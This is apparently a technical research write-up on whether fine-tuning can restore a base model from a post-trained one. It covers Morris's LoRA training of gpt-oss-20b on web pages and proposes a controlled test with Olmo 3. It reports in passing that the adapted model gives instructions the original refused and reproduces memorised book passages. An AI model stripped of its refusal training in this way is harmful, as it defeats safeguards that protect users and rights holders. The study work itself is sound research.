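The method recovers the weights that the fine-tunes share. People publish many LoRA fine-tunes of popular assistants, but combining those would only reproduce the assistant's weights, which are already public. The method could recover an unpublished base only if its developer released several LoRA fine-tunes made directly from it. Horwitz and colleagues knew of no family of foundation models released that way.

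Spectral DeTuning also does not extend to one fully fine-tuned model. Given only W′ = W + Δ, any guess for W is consistent with some Δ, and the published weights give no way to choose between guesses. Several fully fine-tuned models would not be enough either, because the method relies on each update having low rank. If updates can have full rank, as the Tülu 3 update nearly does, every guess for W fits every model exactly.

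Averaging many such models might still cancel some of their changes, but even with LoRA, averaging 12 SFT models in the table reduced the squared error only about fourfold. A majority vote among several models trained from the same base by reinforcement learning could also recover many of the original weights, if each model left most weights untouched and they had not all changed the same ones. But most assistants also go through SFT, which changes nearly every weight.

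Horwitz and colleagues say that full fine-tuning is probably the hardest case for weight recovery. The published attempt on gpt-oss-20b trained a LoRA adapter to change the model's output and recovered none of the original weights.

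## Low-rank fine-tuning on web text: the case of gpt-oss-20b

In August 2025 Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, tried to turn OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b back into a base model by training it briefly on ordinary web pages. Outside a chat, the resulting model produces text much like a base model's. It is unknown how closely its output distribution matches that of the original base model, because OpenAI never released the original.

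### What Morris trained

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two reasoning models with public weights. OpenAI pretrained them on trillions of tokens, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. In post-training, it used reinforcement learning to teach them to reason step by step before answering, and also taught them to refuse some requests. Their harmony chat template has separate channels for reasoning and final answers.

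Morris first tried and failed to get base-model text out of gpt-oss-20b with prompts. According to VentureBeat (2025), he changed his approach after a conversation with John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. He reasoned that a small low-rank update might be enough to bring back the model's old behaviour if most of what it learned in pretraining was still in its weights. He trained a LoRA adapter on about 20,000 documents from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. A LoRA adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. He kept the format close to that of pretraining so that the model would learn as little as possible that was new.

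Writing as jxm, in *gpt-oss-20b-base*, Morris describes a rank-16 adapter on the MLP layers, which process each token separately, at positions 7, 15 and 23 of a 24-layer model. He gives its size as 60,162,048 parameters, or 0.3% of the total. Training ran for 1,500 steps of 16 samples, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per sample, so the model saw at most

1,500 × 16 × 8,192 = 196,608,000 tokens

The actual number of tokens was probably much lower. The run used 24,000 samples from about 20,000 documents, which suggests one document per sample, and few web pages are long enough to fill a sample. Even the upper limit is less than 0.02% of a trillion tokens. The run took four days on eight H200 chips, or 768 chip-hours, whereas pretraining gpt-oss-20b took more than 200,000 chip-hours on the slightly older H100.

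The settings Morris describes do not match the adapter size he reports. Each MLP layer in gpt-oss-20b contains 32 small networks, called experts. Based on the dimensions in OpenAI's model card, a rank-16 adapter on the experts in three layers would have about 22 million parameters. A rank-32 adapter would have 44,236,800 parameters on those experts and 15,925,248 on the attention matrices of all 24 layers. The total is 60,162,048, exactly the size he reports, so Morris may have trained a higher-rank adapter on more of the model than he describes. Because he merged the adapter into the published model, anyone could check this by comparing its attention weights with OpenAI's.

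### What changed and what stayed

The adapted model follows "What is the capital of France?" with more quiz questions, starting with one about the president of Peru. It continues "Hello! How are you doing?" as a reader's comment on an article about the cannabis industry in Florida. It continues a bare web address with a string of advertising codes. It does follow "Why is the sky blue?" with an explanation, but the text rambles and has stray spaces inside words, as in badly extracted web text.

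Morris's model card shows nine such samples, too few to measure how often the model does any of this. VentureBeat reports that the model also gives instructions the original would refuse, and that it reproduced passages from three of the six books Morris tried. The model is very unlikely to have learned those passages from 20,000 web pages, so they must have remained in its weights from earlier training. But without the original model's results on the same six books, we can't tell whether the adapter made the passages easier to extract.

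The fine-tuned model kept some of its assistant behavior. It sometimes still answers like a polite chatbot when the prompt contains "Human:" and "Assistant:" labels. With the harmony template, it can still reason through a problem, though less well than before. jxm warns in the model card that the model won't work as a base model with the template, and recommends starting the prompt with only the special start-of-text token.

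Morris told critics that he had recovered the base model's distribution "with some error", but not its weights. He is clearly right about the weights. On either reading of the parameter count, the adapter did not change the experts in 21 of the 24 layers, which hold about 80% of the model's parameters. The claim about the distribution is harder to judge, because measuring the error requires the base model's probabilities.

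### Two other explanations

Post-training may have taught gpt-oss-20b both how an assistant replies and that almost any text it receives is part of a conversation with one. The adapter could have removed the second lesson and left the first alone. As a simplification, treat the model as a mixture of two ways of continuing a text:

p(y) = c · p_chat(y) + (1 − c) · p_doc(y)

Here c is the weight on the chat continuation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that c for a bare question fell from 0.99 to 0.01 during Morris's training, and that "Human:" and "Assistant:" labels are 300 times as likely in a chat as in a document. By Bayes' rule, adding the labels after training raises the odds of a chat from 1:99 to about 3:1, so c rises to about 0.75. The harmony tokens occur almost only in chats, so they would push c close to 1.

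Morris observed what we would expect from a model like this. It wrote web pages after a bare start token, acted as an assistant some of the time after dialogue labels, and reasoned as usual under its template. The chatbot behaviour after dialogue labels is weak evidence against recovery, because recent base models have also seen assistant transcripts and may continue them in the same way. The reasoning under the template is stronger evidence, because OpenAI describes teaching that skill in post-training. This suggests that Morris recovered, at most, the base model's distribution on documents.

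Even on documents, the model may have moved towards FineWeb and only incidentally towards its base. FineWeb is a different mixture from OpenAI's pretraining data, which focused on science and code and which OpenAI had filtered for hazardous material, especially in biosecurity. If the original base model began 40% of its documents with code and the adapted model began 1% that way, this difference alone would contribute 1.18 nats to the divergence D(base‖adapted). A low learning rate and a short run limit this drift, but they also limit how far the model can return to its base.

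The quiz questions and the reader's comment fit both explanations. A base model would produce such text, and so would a model that no longer defaulted to the chat format or had learned the style of web pages.

### What a small update says about post-training

Even if a rank-16 adapter can undo post-training, post-training was not necessarily a low-rank change. Many different updates can produce the same behaviour, and the smallest of them may be very different from the one the developer's training made.

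In a later paper, *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics. They used fixed random matrices to spread a handful of trained parameters over the whole network. Training 196 parameters raised the model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3 to 53.2, while training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2. Benchmark scores don't measure how much training changed the model, so the 196-parameter result doesn't show that the full training run also made a tiny change.

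The same paper gives a reason to doubt that a small adapter could restore a whole distribution. On GSM8K, training 13 parameters raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91% with reinforcement learning but only to 83% with SFT, which worked best with at least a million parameters. Morris and colleagues attribute the gap to the amount of information in the training signal. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per sampled answer, so their GSM8K runs, with 7,500 problems, four answers per problem and three passes, supplied at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. SFT has to fit every token of its examples, including details that don't affect the score. Training on FineWeb is also next-token training, and the base distribution consists largely of such details. An adapter might therefore be large enough to stop a model from answering questions but too small to restore the base model's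 probabilities.

Direct measurements of weight updates are also evidence against the low-rank reading. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* counts the directions in an update that are at least 1% as strong as the strongest one. In an SFT update to Qwen2.5-0.5B, 97.3% of directions met this threshold, compared with 99.6% in random noise. The strongest direction held 4.2% of the update's squared size, compared with 0.6% in noise. The update therefore had a few strong directions and very many weak ones. Training the same model on Wikipedia gave almost the same figures (97.2% and 4.0%), so this shape is not specific to assistant training.

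The tail might still matter little to the model's behavior. One experiment in the same paper kept only roughly the strongest eighth of the directions in Qwen3-0.6B's post-training update. The discarded directions held 59% of the update's squared size, but accuracy on 300 GSM8K problems fell by only 4.2 points, so a limited set of directions was enough to largely preserve this one skill. However, an eighth of the directions in one of gpt-oss-20b's 2,880-wide matrices would be 360, far more than 16 or 32, and accuracy in mathematics is a much less strict test than matching a distribution.

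### A test with a known base model

A researcher could repeat Morris's procedure on a model family with a public base checkpoint and measure the error. Olmo 3 is a good choice because its pretraining data and checkpoints are public. The researcher should first confirm that the fine-tuned model was trained from the released base model. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* reports that in OLMo 2 1B, the main released base model and the SFT model have unrelated weights, with a cosine similarity of 0.00. A midtraining checkpoint on another branch matches the SFT model at 0.995. A comparison with the main release would therefore measure the SFT model's distance from the wrong base.

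The experiment needs four models: the original base, the post-trained model, the post-trained model after LoRA training on web pages (the adapted model), and a control. The control is the original base model after exactly the same LoRA training, with the same pages in the same order. On each kind of text, the share of the gap that the adapter closed is

1 − D(base‖adapted) / D(base‖post)

Suppose the post-trained model starts 0.40 nats per token from the base and the adapted model ends 0.10 away, so the adapter has closed 75% of the gap. If the control has also moved 0.08 nats from the base, the remaining gap probably comes mostly from the web pages and not from leftover post-training. A small divergence between the control and the adapted model would support this. If the control has hardly moved, the remaining gap is probably left over from post-training.

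Glass and colleagues ran a similar control for their brevity edit. After the same RLHF, brief replies averaged 95.9 tokens from unedited models and 59.4 from edited ones, so RLHF alone did not produce the short replies.

The divergence has to cover several kinds of held-out text, because the competing explanations differ in where they expect the adapter to fail.

| If the adapter... | Web pages | Code and scientific papers | Chat template |
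|---|---|---|---|
| restored the base distribution | Small divergence | Small | Small |
| only removed the expectation of a chat | Small | Small | Large |
| mainly taught the style of web pages | Small | Larger than on web pages | Large |

Web pages alone cannot separate the three. Training a second adapter on a sample of Olmo 3's own pretraining data would also help. If that adapter came much closer to the base model than the FineWeb adapter did, the choice of documents would account for the difference.

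Researchers should calculate the divergence over the whole vocabulary and at every position. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) compared Llama 3 8B with its fine-tuned versions using a measure that needs less computation. It considered only the first token of the answer, kept the fine-tuned model's ten most likely options and rescaled their probabilities to sum to one. If those ten tokens have a total probability of 0.99 in the fine-tuned model and 0.30 in the base, in the same proportions, the rescaled distributions are identical and the measure is zero, even though the true divergence is at least 1.14 nats.

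Two models could have a low average divergence and still differ in the traits that post-training is known to change, so the test should measure those traits too.

- For variety, compare the branching factor at the same position in each reply, at a temperature of 1. The adapted model should match the base on each prompt and not just on average.
- For calibration, use the probabilities of the answer options in multiple-choice questions, with the same plain format for every model.
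- For word choice, sampling is expensive. At the rate at which the base Llama 3.2 3B used "nuanced", ten occurrences would take about 17 million words of output. It is cheaper to compare the probability that each model gives to such words at the places where people used them.
- For sycophancy, compare the models question by question, with a neutral remark as a control. The target is the base model's rate, not zero.

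Testing how well the model predicts people's choices in psychology experiments would also be useful, because Binz and colleagues found that post-training reduced this ability in almost every pair of models.

None of these traits is enough alone. The pilot in *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) trained a rank-32 adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 797 examples written without one rhetorical habit of language models: denying one thing in order to assert another. The density of the habit fell from 61.4 to 4.7. The training examples were plain assistant replies, so a model can lose a conspicuous mark of post-training without training on base-style data.

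To test how much adapter size matters, the researcher would vary the rank from 1 to several hundred, add a run that trains all the weights, and vary the data from about 2 million to 2 billion tokens. Each update size needs its own learning rate. Morris and colleagues tried seven rates for each and averaged over three random seeds. The weights should also be stored as 32-bit numbers during training. In the first runs for the rank study, 16-bit storage rounded away so many small changes that 77% to 98% of the weights never changed.

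If raising the adapter's rank past a low value stopped reducing the error, however much data it was trained on, a small update would be enough for as much recovery as this method can give. If the error kept falling as the rank rose, the weak directions would matter. Neither result would establish the rank of the original change, but researchers can test that directly when the base weights are public. They can subtract only the strongest r directions of the post-training update from the post-trained weights and measure the remaining divergence from the base model, without any training. If subtracting 16 directions per matrix removed most of the divergence, the original change would be low-rank in its effects, regardless of the size of the remaining directions.

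### Parts of the test that exist

No published study appears to have run the whole comparison. Morris told VentureBeat that he planned to try the method on post-trained models such as Qwen's, which would have let him check it against real base models. But his 2026 paper is about learning mathematics and does not test base recovery.

Other studies address parts of this question. Xu and colleagues came closest to repeating the procedure by training on educational web pages, but they evaluated the output only with AI-text detectors. Bach and colleagues measured divergence from the base model, but they trained on instructions rather than documents. Huang and colleagues found that the model's behaviour recovered but its output distribution did not, though they were reversing a fine-tuned tone rather than an assistant's post-training.

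In the rank study, Qwen3-0.6B's base model has a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) of 18.1 on Wikipedia text, and the post-trained version has 50.1, a difference in loss of 1.02 nats per token. Training the post-trained version on web pages would probably close much of that gap. But a perplexity of 18.1 would not prove that the model had returned to its base, because a model can reach the same average loss while making different predictions, and enough training on pages similar to the Wikipedia text could push its perplexity below the base model's.
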